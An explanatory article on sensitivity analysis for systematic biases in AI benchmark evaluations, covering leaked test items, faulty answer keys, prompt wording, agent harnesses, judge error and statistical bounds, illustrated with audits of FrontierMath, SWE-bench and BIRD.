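# Sensitivity analysis for small systematic departures in AI evaluation data

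## What a small systematic departure is and why more data does not remove it

Sensitivity analysis examines how far a result would move if the assumptions behind it were slightly wrong. Epidemiologists, economists and survey researchers have long used it, and it also applies to AI evaluations, which measure what an AI system can do or how often it misbehaves. An evaluation starts with raw records, such as answers to questions, votes between two chatbots, or conversations that a monitor flagged. Evaluators use an assumed model, a statistical description of the data, to turn these records into a number that estimates the target quantity, which is what they want to know. A systematic departure is a difference between the data and the assumed model that runs in a consistent direction, so repetition does not average it out. Even a small one can matter because competing systems are often only a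 few points apart.

Take a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a language model that answers 80% of them correctly. Reporting that share as the model's accuracy looks like no assumption at all. But Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that it presupposes classical test theory, an early twentieth-century framework for scoring exams. An observed score φ is the sum of a true score θ and an error ε:

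φ = θ + ε

The error is assumed to average zero and to be uncorrelated with the true score. For the benchmark, this means the answer key is right, the questions are a fair sample, and whatever raises or lowers the result on single questions cancels out over many of them. Jo and Wilson find this assumption somewhat reasonable for people sitting an exam but poor for language models, whose scores shift with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding text. They add a separate term to the equation for each of these shifts. These terms need not average to zero within one benchmark, written by one team in one style.

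In announcing its report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). If some of the questions leaked into the model's training data, the 80% is still correct as benchmark accuracy but too high as an estimate of generalized accuracy. The target in what follows is generalized accuracy, which is also what "true accuracy" means.

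### Random error

A different draw of questions from the same source would have given a slightly different score. So would a second run, if the model's answers vary from run to run. This scatter is random error, and the standard error is its typical size. For a share p of correct answers on n independent questions,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many questions, because the number of questions is under the square root.

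A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, here from 76.5% to 83.5%. If evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times, and the assumed model held, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. The actual share of intervals that contain it is called the coverage.

To compare two models, an evaluator starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two are equally accurate, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. By convention, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if that probability is below 5%. Statistical power is the probability that such a test detects a real difference of a given size, and it rises with the number of questions. In an example with plausible values, Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a test needs about 969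 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference.

### The same benchmark with a two-point bias

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 78%, but one question in ten leaked into its training data and it gets 98% of those right. Its expected score is 0.9 × 78% + 0.1 × 98% = 80%. The two-point gap is the bias, and a faulty answer key or a lenient grader could produce one of the same size. If more questions are added to the benchmark and a tenth of them still leak, the expected score stays at 80%.

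The average squared error of a score is its bias squared plus its standard error (SE) squared, and adding questions shrinks only the standard error. If the random error is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a score with bias b contains the true value with probability Φ(1.96 − b/SE) − Φ(−1.96 − b/SE), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Questions | Standard error (points) | Half-width of the 95% interval (points) | Bias in standard errors | Actual coverage |
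|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 500 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.1% |

At 100 questions the interval is so wide that a two-point bias hardly matters. At 500 the interval that claims 95% coverage has about 80%. At 10,000 it typically runs from 79.2% to 80.8%, and it almost never contains the true 78%. The score itself has become slightly better on the way, since its random part has nearly gone. The claim about its precision has become false. (An evaluator who can put a limit on the bias can widen the interval to allow for it.)

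The bias equals the standard error at 400 questions, and with more questions it accounts for most of the squared error. An estimate from 10,000 questions with this bias is about as accurate as one from 400 questions without it.

Bias also makes tests reject a true null hypothesis too often. Suppose two models are equally able, but only one of them saw the leaked questions, which raises its score by two points. With the 969 questions in Miller's example and the same spread in the data, the difference in scores is "significant" about 46% of the time, where the evaluator expects 5%. With 10,000 questions it is almost always significant, because more data makes the test more sensitive to a two-point difference whether it comes from bias or skill.

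If both models saw the leaked questions and gained equally, the bias would cancel when their scores were compared. Physicists deliberately use this kind of cancellation. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) recommends measuring ratios, in which many systematic errors, including unknown ones, should cancel. The bias cancels only if it is the same in both quantities being compared, which is a further assumption.

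In one study of vaccine surveys, neither a large sample nor comparing results over time removed the bias. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with official counts of first vaccine doses. The largest survey, which recruited through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week, but by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. The team allowed for a 10% error in the official count, which could explain at most ten of those points. An Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, recruited more carefully, produced intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculated that for a while in April the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. Its bias had also grown from a few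 points in January, so it overstated the rise in vaccination as well as the level.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same growth with √n as in the table's fourth column, but for election polling, with a fixed sampling fraction and a fixed correlation between answering the poll and voting a certain way. In the 2024 US presidential election, the poll's errors on Trump's vote share were larger in the states with larger samples.

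### Error bars for evaluations since 2024

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote his paper when most benchmark tables gave no measure of uncertainty. He asked evaluators to treat their questions as a random draw from an unseen super-population, and the standard errors and intervals above follow from that assumption. Much of the paper covers cases where the simple formula gives intervals of the wrong width. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, many questions share a passage, so they are not independent. Allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. To compare two models, he recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question, which removes the scatter caused by some questions being harder than others. The gain depends on how strongly the two models' scores are correlated across questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations*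 (2024), a plain-language summary, gives correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models.

All of this concerns random error. Miller writes each score as a mean plus a component that averages to zero, and his equations have no term for a wrong answer key or a leaked question. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises frameworks like his for assuming true labels even when another language model does the grading. Miller discusses bias only when he warns against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) to get steadier scores. In his example of a true/false test, lowering the temperature to zero raises the expected score from two thirds to three quarters. The steadier score then measures the model at a setting the evaluator did not set out to study.

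Later work has mostly refined the width of these intervals. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the normal approximation behind them fails on small benchmarks. NIST's report offers regression models that can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check.

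Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, comes closest to the problem of bias. He took 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, and had three judges (models that score outputs) rate each match under five wordings of the instructions. He then simulated an evaluator who uses one judge and one wording, and treated the average over all fifteen combinations as the true value. The evaluator's 95% intervals had reasonable coverage at 100 matches but only 78% coverage at 2,000. The choice of judge is initially a matter of chance, but once it is made, that judge's leniency or severity applies to every match and acts as a bias. Averaging over several judges and wordings restored the coverage. However, an error shared by all three judges would also be present in the average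 used as the true value, so the simulation could not reveal it. Messing says that finding such an error takes outside data on the right answers.

Benchmark reporting falls short of even Miller's standard. According to Messing, the coding benchmark SWE-bench reports no interval, and several other benchmarks account only for variation between reruns of the same questions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the published intervals do not overlap for four of the sixteen pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for the software harness through which each model acts, the intervals overlapped for all sixteen pairs.

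### Statistical and systematic uncertainty in physics

Particle physicists have distinguished statistical from systematic error for decades and usually report them as separate numbers. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a series on validating AI methods in physics, explains that statistical uncertainty comes from finite samples and typically scales as 1/√N, while systematic uncertainty comes from imperfect modelling, instruments or theory and does not necessarily fall with more data. *How to Incorporate Systematic Effects into Parameter Determination* (2023) adds that a systematic effect can shift a whole series of repeated experiments in the same way, so the spread of the results may not reveal it. The distinction became more pressing as samples grew. According to *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, experiments in the 1950s and 1960s had a few hundred events at best and statistical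 errors of about 10%, which were much larger than most systematic errors. Once statistical errors fell to 0.1%, physicists had to treat systematic errors more rigorously.

Barlow, in *Systematic Errors*, gives the example of a physicist who counts N decays of some type among N_T in total, then divides the fraction N/N_T by the detector's efficiency η to get the true rate, N/(ηN_T). The scatter in N/N_T falls as events accumulate, but the uncertainty in η stays unless somebody measures η better. When a judge model grades a benchmark, its error rate plays the role of η. Grading more answers with the same judge does not reduce the uncertainty in that error rate, but a separate calibration does, such as checking the judge against a few hundred answers that experts grade by hand.

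Barlow also sorts biases by what the experimenter knows. A steel rule calibrated at 15°C reads wrongly in a warm laboratory. If the experimenter knows both temperatures and the expansion coefficient, the correction is exact and no uncertainty remains. If nobody has thought of expansion, the result contains a mistake, and only a consistency check might expose it. Barlow reserves the term "systematic error" for a third case, in which the experimenter knows that the rule has expanded but knows the room's temperature only to within a few degrees.

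Andrey Seryakov, a former CERN physicist who now studies AI behaviour independently, applies the distinction to language models in a post on the forum LessWrong that he presents as an extension of Miller. In his own experiment, he put Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in a fixed poker situation with a weak hand and changed only the opponent's name, with 400 runs per name and 1,000 with no name. With one male and one female name, he found a significant difference and concluded that the model was sexist. With ten names, the pattern by sex disappeared. The model played more aggressively against Charlotte and much less so against Emma. When he raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, the effect appeared for different names, in some cases in the opposite direction.

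With 400 runs, the standard error of a proportion is at most 2.5 points, so the first comparison was reasonably precise. But that precision had no bearing on whether two names can represent two sexes. The experiment is also small. Ten names at two temperatures make twenty comparisons, of which about one would pass a 5% test by chance. Seryakov mentions no correction for this, so some of the movement between temperatures may be random error. The first conclusion fails regardless of how much of that movement is random.

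Seryakov advises looking for conditions that ought not to affect the result, varying them, and then either adding the resulting change to the uncertainty or restricting the conclusion to the conditions tested. He does not say how to add the change, because he considers systematic error "an art" with no mathematical foundation. Barlow calls it a widespread myth that the standard techniques do not apply to systematic error. Once an experimenter has identified an uncertain quantity and given it a range, finding its effect on the result is an ordinary calculation. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Seryakov is talking mainly about thinking of conditions to vary, such as the temperature or the names, for which no formula exists, and Barlow is talking about calculating the effect afterwards.

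Once an evaluator has thought of a possible departure, they can answer three questions about it. The first is how much a departure of a given size would change the result. The evaluator can calculate this with sensitivity analysis, without any evidence that the departure exists. The second is whether there is a sign of the departure in the data. Analysts look for one in the residuals, the differences between the observations and the fitted model's predictions. The third is how large the departure can still be if they find no sign of it. A departure that shifts the headline number usually has other visible effects, and the absence of such an effect, in data that would have shown it, limits how large the departure can be.

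## Listing the ways the assumed model could be slightly wrong

An evaluator first writes down one assumption behind the headline result and defines a sensitivity parameter, a number that measures how far the assumption fails and is zero when it holds. The evaluator then uses this parameter to derive the shift in the headline result and the predicted effect, a change in something else that they can observe.

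Take the assumption that a benchmark's answer key is right. Let κ be the share of questions with a wrong key and a the model's true accuracy. On a question with a wrong key, the model scores only if it gives the particular wrong answer that the key demands, which happens with some probability m. If these questions are otherwise no harder than the rest, the expected score is

(1 − κ)a + κm

and the shift is −κ(a − m). With a true accuracy of 85%, wrong keys on 5% of the questions and m = 1%, the score falls by 0.05 × 84 = 4.2 points, to 80.8%.

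A slightly weaker model graded with a faultless key would also score 80.8%, so detecting the problem requires looking at the answers to individual questions. More capable models succeed more often on a sound question, but if the key is wrong, they agree on the right answer and all lose the point, so success no longer rises with ability. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) uses this pattern to search for faulty questions. It calculates the range where certain statistics for each question should lie if a single overall ability explains the responses, and experts then review the questions outside that range. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

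The size of the shift also depends on whether the headline result is one model's accuracy or the gap between two models. If m is the same for both models, wrong keys multiply the gap between their scores by 1 − κ. Wrong keys on 5% of the questions therefore reduce a three-point lead to 2.85 points, but they lower an accuracy of 85% by more than four points.

### Seven departures and their predicted effects

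The table applies the same steps to seven departures. The headline result is one model's score, a is again its true accuracy, and g is the gain in accuracy on a question the model saw in training.

| Departure | Sensitivity parameter | Shift in the score | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | κ, the share of questions with a wrong key | −κ(a − m) | Strong models give the same rejected answer |
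| Training on test items | λ, the share of questions that leaked | +λg | Higher accuracy on questions published before the model's training cutoff than on similar later ones |
| Question wording | δ, accuracy on the benchmark's wording minus average accuracy over other natural wordings | +δ | Answers to the same question change with its wording |
| Test harness and computing environment | h, the net share of tasks that the set-up turns from success into failure | −h | Timeouts, crashes and cut-off replies in the logs |
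| Judge error | f, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and r, the share of right answers it rejects | f(1 − a) − ra | The judge disagrees with experts on a sample of answers |
| Dependence between items | ρ, the correlation between results within a group of k questions | None, but the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ) | Residuals within a group resemble each other |
| Drift | d, the monthly change in the score of an unchanged model | d × months between runs | A reference model's score changes between runs |

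Evaluators can look for some of these effects in records they already have, such as logs or answers to individual questions. Others require new data, such as a second run with reworded questions.

Unlike most departures, dependence between items leaves the expected score unchanged but makes the confidence interval too narrow, as the shared passages did in Miller's DROP example. The worst case is a benchmark in which all the questions form one group. Jo and Wilson point out that this is normal for wording, since one team or pipeline phrases every question. In that case, the standard error approaches σ√ρ as the number of questions grows, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result and ρ is the correlation between results. For a model with 80% accuracy, σ is 0.4, so a correlation of only 0.01 keeps the standard error above four points however many questions the benchmark has. The residuals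 do not reveal the dependence, because there is no second group to compare with. In practice the dependence acts as a bias, and the evaluator has to treat it under question wording.

### Faulty questions and tests

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives the original total as 350, so the 42% refers to the whole benchmark. The error rate was similar in the easier tiers (128 of 300 problems) and the hardest tier (19 of 50).

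Childs (2026), in an essay on errors in AI grading, reports that the same frontier model's score rose from about a third to about three quarters on the corrected problems. This rise of about 42 points is as large as the share of faulty problems. The corrections alone could explain it only if the model failed nearly every faulty problem before the corrections and solved nearly every one afterwards. The figures are rounded, and different settings in the two runs may account for part of the rise.

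SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model reads a bug report for open-source software and changes the code, which must then pass tests the model cannot see. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required details missing from the bug report, such as a particular function name.

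The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that models often fail, and unfair tests are more common among those. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. Since o3 regularly passed the tests for the other 362 tasks, few of those tests can be rejecting correct work, although some may be accepting incorrect work. So 16.4% is a much better value for κ than 59.4%.

Departures can also interact. OpenAI noticed that its later model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning contained details from the software's release notes, including the parameter. In the formula for wrong keys, a model that has memorized what the test requires has a high m, so the fault lowers its score little or not at all. The fault lowers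 the score of a model without that memory by the full amount, so wrong keys can bias the comparison between the two.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all 731 tasks are broken, which is between the two reviews' results. Nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

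*SALUS* (2026) is the only one of these audits that used a random sample. It drew 200 of the 1,534 development tasks in BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and found errors in 68. Because the sample was random, it supports a confidence interval for the error rate in the whole set, roughly 27% to 41%.

| Benchmark | Tasks under review | Faulty share of those tasks | Faulty share of the benchmark |
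|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 42% | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 59.4% | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | 70% (agents), 87% (engineers) | 27.4% to 34.1% |
| BIRD | 200 at random | 34% | 27% to 41% |

A model can sometimes pass a faulty task. Frontier models reached 80.3% on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of those tasks were broken, at least a third of the broken ones must be passable, because the score could not otherwise exceed 70%. Some are passable because their tests are too lax and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named lax tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agents' review. Strict tests lower scores and lax tests raise them, so an evaluator should give each kind its own parameter. An audit's total is an upper limit for κ only if the audit was complete.

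Auditors also disagree. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students examined 250 answers that graders had rejected and decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of these answers and disagreed on 56. In 53 of those 56, only one of the two blamed the benchmark. A range for κ should allow for this disagreement as well as the audit's sampling error.

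### Question wording

Jo and Wilson measured the effect of wording on seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to seven billion parameters. They used eight tasks, such as picking the word that rhymes with another or spotting the sarcastic sentence. For each question they drew 20 alternative versions from about 150 written by people and a language model, and reordered any answer options. δ is the accuracy on the original wording minus the average accuracy over these versions.

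The deviations reached 15 points in both directions. On the rhyming task, Llama-3B scored lower with the original wording than its average over the other versions, while Qwen-7B and Gemma-4B scored higher than theirs. Random variation in the answers is too small to explain this. Even the smallest task has 146 questions with 20 answers each, so the standard error of the difference due to this variation is at most about 1.3 points.

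Because the direction of the bias varies, an evaluator cannot subtract a standard correction for wording, and the range for δ must include values on both sides of zero. Comparing models does not remove the bias either. If δ can range from −3 to +3 points for each of two models, the gap between them can be wrong by up to six points. With the original wording of a causal judgment task, a smaller Qwen model outscored a larger Qwen model, and a smaller Gemma model outscored a larger Gemma model. Both orders reversed when Jo and Wilson averaged over the alternative versions.

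Larger models seem less sensitive. The same researchers found deviations of up to about eight points for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on a film-recommendation task, and somewhat larger ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. For a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates, staff tried several prompts and temperatures with the reasoning model gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. They found no statistically significant differences and think prompts typically have a small effect on such models. But a score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of three points, so this test could easily miss a wording effect of two or three points.

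### Harness and computing environment

Many evaluations now test agents, models that use tools over many steps. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives the model its tools, manages what it can see of its earlier work, and stops it. Whether a harness effect is a departure depends on the target quantity. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that evaluators who want to know about the model should test it in several harnesses, while those who want to know about a finished product can treat its harness as part of what they measure.

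The reported effects vary a great deal:

- *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code.
- On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's Gradient Updates reports differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.
- Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of zero to eight points for the same model. Only the largest had a 95% interval that excluded zero.
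- In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models kept the same order in all three harness settings. The best of three attempts differed by at most 0.035 on the benchmark's scale, although Kimi's average over three attempts differed by up to 0.055.

Part of this spread is probably due to the choice of harnesses, since a basic harness and a product built for the model differ more than two mature products do. The benchmark matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measures how well rankings of the same models agree across harnesses. Its estimates have wide intervals and run from 0.15 (almost zero to 0.58) on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 (0.63 to 0.95) on CORE-Bench Hard. An evaluator should therefore take the range for h from the benchmark being evaluated, if possible.

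Differences of a few points may also be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which single run they used. Running each harness once is therefore not enough to establish a three-point effect.

Logs give better evidence of how a harness affects the result. Vats and Golev found that each harness had its own failures, which recurred with different models. For instance, agents in OpenHands tended to hit the turn limit, and those in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out.

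An agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model, harness and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six settings for computing resources. The score was six points higher with no cap than at the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, providing up to five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

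The obvious predicted effect is the share of tasks that fail because of the infrastructure. It fell from 5.8% at the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% without a cap. The score did not change significantly between the first two settings, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. When the cap was then removed, infrastructure failures fell by 1.6 points but the score rose by almost four. With more memory, the agent could also complete approaches that needed large software packages or heavy computation. An evaluator who took the 2.1% as an upper limit on the shift in score would have underestimated it by nearly a factor of two. A predicted effect is useful only if the evaluator knows how it relates to the shift, and here that relation changed with the setting.

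### Choosing the range

The next step requires a plausible range for each parameter. An evaluator can take it from past audits or from judgment.

Past audits provide measurements, but their samples may be unrepresentative. OpenAI, for example, examined SWE-bench Verified after slowing progress had given it reason for suspicion, and benchmarks that nobody has reason to audit may have fewer faults. On the other hand, reviews miss faults. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having three experts check each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500, and the 82 flawed tasks were among those 500. BIRD's maintainers changed 21 of the 68 faulty tasks that *SALUS* reports when they updated the benchmark in November 2025, but left the other 47, or 23.5% of the sample, unchanged. A label such as "verified" therefore does not justify setting κ close to zero.

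For an unaudited benchmark of the same kind, these figures support a range for κ from zero to about 40%, which is too wide to be very useful. A small audit of the benchmark itself is better. Reviewing 200 random questions estimates the faulty share to within about seven percentage points, not counting reviewer error.

Evaluators have to use judgment when nobody has measured the departure. For example, Anthropic has noticed that agents' pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when it is busy, but has not measured by how much. An evaluator who compares a morning run with an evening run therefore has to guess a range for the difference, and one who likes the result may guess too narrow a range. This is harder to do if the evaluator settles the range, and the reasons for it, before calculating how it affects the result. Where an audit exists, it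 is sensible to start from its range and use judgment only for the differences between the audited benchmark and the current one.

### Departures missing from the list

Giving every listed parameter a wide range does not account for a departure missing from the list. If the listed departures can move a score by three points in total and an omitted one moves it by four, the true value lies outside the evaluator's reported range, and the evaluator cannot detect this from the calculation.

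OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro shows how this can happen. In February 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that the benchmark was imperfect but supported switching to it with evidence that models had memorised less of it than of the older benchmark. That evidence concerned λ and did not address faulty tests, even though unfair tests had been one of OpenAI's two main complaints about the older one. Its later audit found faulty tests in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks.

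Going through the evaluation stage by stage makes it less likely that the list will miss a possible error. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates divides the process into the benchmark set-up (prompt, sampling settings, harness, computing environment and scoring) and access to the model (programming interface, intermediary services, provider and hardware). Epoch AI's staff found errors at the second stage that examining the questions alone would not have revealed. Some providers cut replies short, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason.

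It also helps to ask what could have lowered the score at each stage, as well as what could have raised it. Childs argues that evaluators hunt for inflated scores but rarely investigate disappointing ones. His evidence comes mostly from his own research system, where a grader's scores indicated for about two weeks that nothing the system learned in one domain carried over to another. He found the fault when he noticed that the grader gave exactly the same score, 1.64, for a related source, an unrelated one and shuffled data.

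## Calculating how far a departure would move the result

Once evaluators have a plausible range for the sensitivity parameter, they can calculate how much the result would change across it. The right calculation depends on what they know about the departure.

| Calculation | What the evaluator needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | A formula for the result and a small departure | The approximate shift |
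| Worst-case bounds | An upper limit on the share of faulty data | Every value the target quantity could have |
| Tipping point | A conclusion, but no range for the departure | The smallest departure that would overturn the conclusion |
| Bias-aware interval | A standard error and an upper limit on the bias | An interval that allows for both chance and bias |

### Local sensitivity

If a departure is small, the bias is approximately the slope of the estimate multiplied by the size of the departure. For an estimate θ that depends on an assumed value s,

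bias ≈ (dθ/ds) × (error in s)

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a model's answers, including a share f of the wrong ones, and rejects a share r of the right ones. For a model with true accuracy a, the share it accepts is q = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f, and therefore

a = (q − f)/(1 − f − r)

With f = 10% and r = 5% from a calibration against experts, the corrected accuracy is 0.70/0.85 = 82.4%. The slopes are

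da/df = −(1 − a)/(1 − f − r) = −0.21

da/dr = a/(1 − f − r) = 0.97

The corrected accuracy is about 0.4 points too high if f is really 12%, and about 1.9 points too low if r is really 7%. An error in r shifts the result nearly five times as much as an equal error in f, because most of the answers are right. Any additional expert grading is therefore better used to measure r.

The approximation gets worse as the departure grows. If f were 40%, the slope would predict a fall of 6.2 points, but putting 40% into the formula gives 9.6. Recomputing the result is safer when the evaluator can easily do it. Slopes are more useful when a model takes a long time to refit or there are many assumptions to compare.

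Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*, brought this calculation to economic models that analysts fit to several features of the data at once. Economists call these features moments. If the assumed model is wrong about moment j by a small amount cⱼ, the bias is approximately

k₁c₁ + k₂c₂ + …

where kⱼ, the sensitivity, is the weight with which an error in moment j enters the estimate. The weights follow from the fitted model, so a critic who doubts one assumption can put in their own value of cⱼ without refitting anything. (Removing the most influential data points is a related check, but it tests dependence on particular observations.)

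### Worst-case bounds

Sometimes an evaluator knows roughly how many items are faulty but not how the faults affect the score. For example, a model might get 80 points on a benchmark of 100 questions, five of which the grader scored arbitrarily. The grader may have accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones on those five, and nobody knows which questions they are.

Between zero and five of the 80 points come from the faulty questions. The other 75 to 80 come from the 95 sound questions, so accuracy on those is between 75/95 = 78.9% and 80/95 = 84.2%.

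Correct scoring of all 100 questions would add between zero and five points, one for each faulty question that the model really answered correctly. The total is lowest, at 75 + 0, if the grader accepted five wrong answers, and highest, at 80 + 5, if it rejected five right ones. The accuracy on all questions is therefore between 75% and 85%.

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, proved the general version. If Q is the observed share and at most a share λ of the data is faulty, the true share lies

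- between Q − λ and Q + λ for all items
- between (Q − λ)/(1 − λ) and Q/(1 − λ) for the sound items,

in both cases cut off at 0 and 1. Nobody can narrow these ranges without further information, because for every value inside them some pattern of faults would produce exactly the observed score.

The range for the sound questions also applies to the whole benchmark if faults are unrelated to whether the model answers correctly. Horowitz and Manski call this case contaminated sampling and the general case corrupted sampling. Evaluators should not assume contaminated sampling without a reason. For instance, if question writers make more mistakes on hard questions, the model's accuracy will be lower on the faulty questions than on the sound ones.

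Similar bounds exist for scores that are not simply right or wrong. If a grader gives marks from 0 to 10 and up to 5% of the marks are arbitrary, the lowest possible average comes from replacing the top 5% of marks with zeros. The median is less sensitive to faulty marks. Under corrupted sampling, the true median lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the observed marks, however extreme the faulty ones are.

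The faults in FrontierMath may have come close to the worst case. A model originally scored about 33%, and 42% of the problems were faulty, so the worst-case upper bound on its score was about 75%. The same model scored roughly that on the corrected problems, so an evaluator would probably have been wrong to dismiss the upper end of the range as unrealistic.

### Tipping points

When nobody has a good range for a departure, an evaluator can instead calculate how large it must be to overturn the conclusion.

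Suppose model A answers 83% of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 80%, so A leads by 30 questions. On some questions, the answer key may list A's answer when B's is correct. Correcting one of these errors means A has one fewer correct answer and B has one more, so the lead shrinks by two. The tipping point, which is the number of such errors that would erase the lead, is therefore half the lead, or 15 questions (1.5% of the benchmark) in this example.

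The audits of FrontierMath, SWE-bench and BIRD found faulty shares of at least 16%, more than ten times this tipping point. However, a faulty question can shift the lead by two only if A alone got the point for it. Suppose A alone got the point on 65 questions and B alone on 35. Then 15 of those 65 would need a key that wrongly favours A. Experts can check 65 questions much more cheaply than 1,000. (Questions that both models failed can each shift the lead by one, so they come next.)

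The tipping point also depends on how the wrong answer keys affect each model's score. Suppose two equally able models are scored against the same wrong keys, and A has memorised half of them while B has memorised none. A's lead is then half the share of faulty questions, so 6% faulty questions produce a three-point lead. If both models are equally likely to match a wrong key, faulty questions shrink a true lead but cannot create one. Evaluators who report a tipping point should therefore state the mechanism they assumed.

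A tipping point becomes informative when it can be compared with outside evidence. In *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science*, Díaz, Lee and colleagues (2023) reanalysed a study of nifurtimox, a drug for the parasitic infection Chagas disease. More than 90% of the untreated patients had dropped out over 30 years, so the researchers could not simply compare the two groups. They counted every treated patient who had dropped out as uncured, which left a cure rate of 16 in 55. Their sensitivity parameter was the share of treated patients who would have recovered without the drug. The drug's effect was statistically significant as long as this share was below 19%, and estimates from other studies were about 5% or less.

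### Comparing deployments with different users

Two models tested on a benchmark answer the same questions, but two deployed systems usually have different users. If users choose which system to use, a difference in outcomes may reflect differences between the two groups of users.

Suppose a company offers an old and a new version of an assistant. An analyst pairs 1,000 users of the new version with 1,000 users of the old one, matching them on country, subscription and type of task. Harmful answers are reported by 90 users of the new version and 60 users of the old one, so the risk ratio is 1.5. Both users report a harmful answer in 25 pairs, only the new version's user does in 65, and only the old version's user does in 35.

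McNemar's test, a standard test for such pairs, uses only the 100 pairs with a single report. If the version makes no difference and chance decides which user in a pair has the new one, the report comes from the new version's user with probability one half. The probability that the new version's user made the report in 65 or more of the 100 pairs is then about 0.2%.

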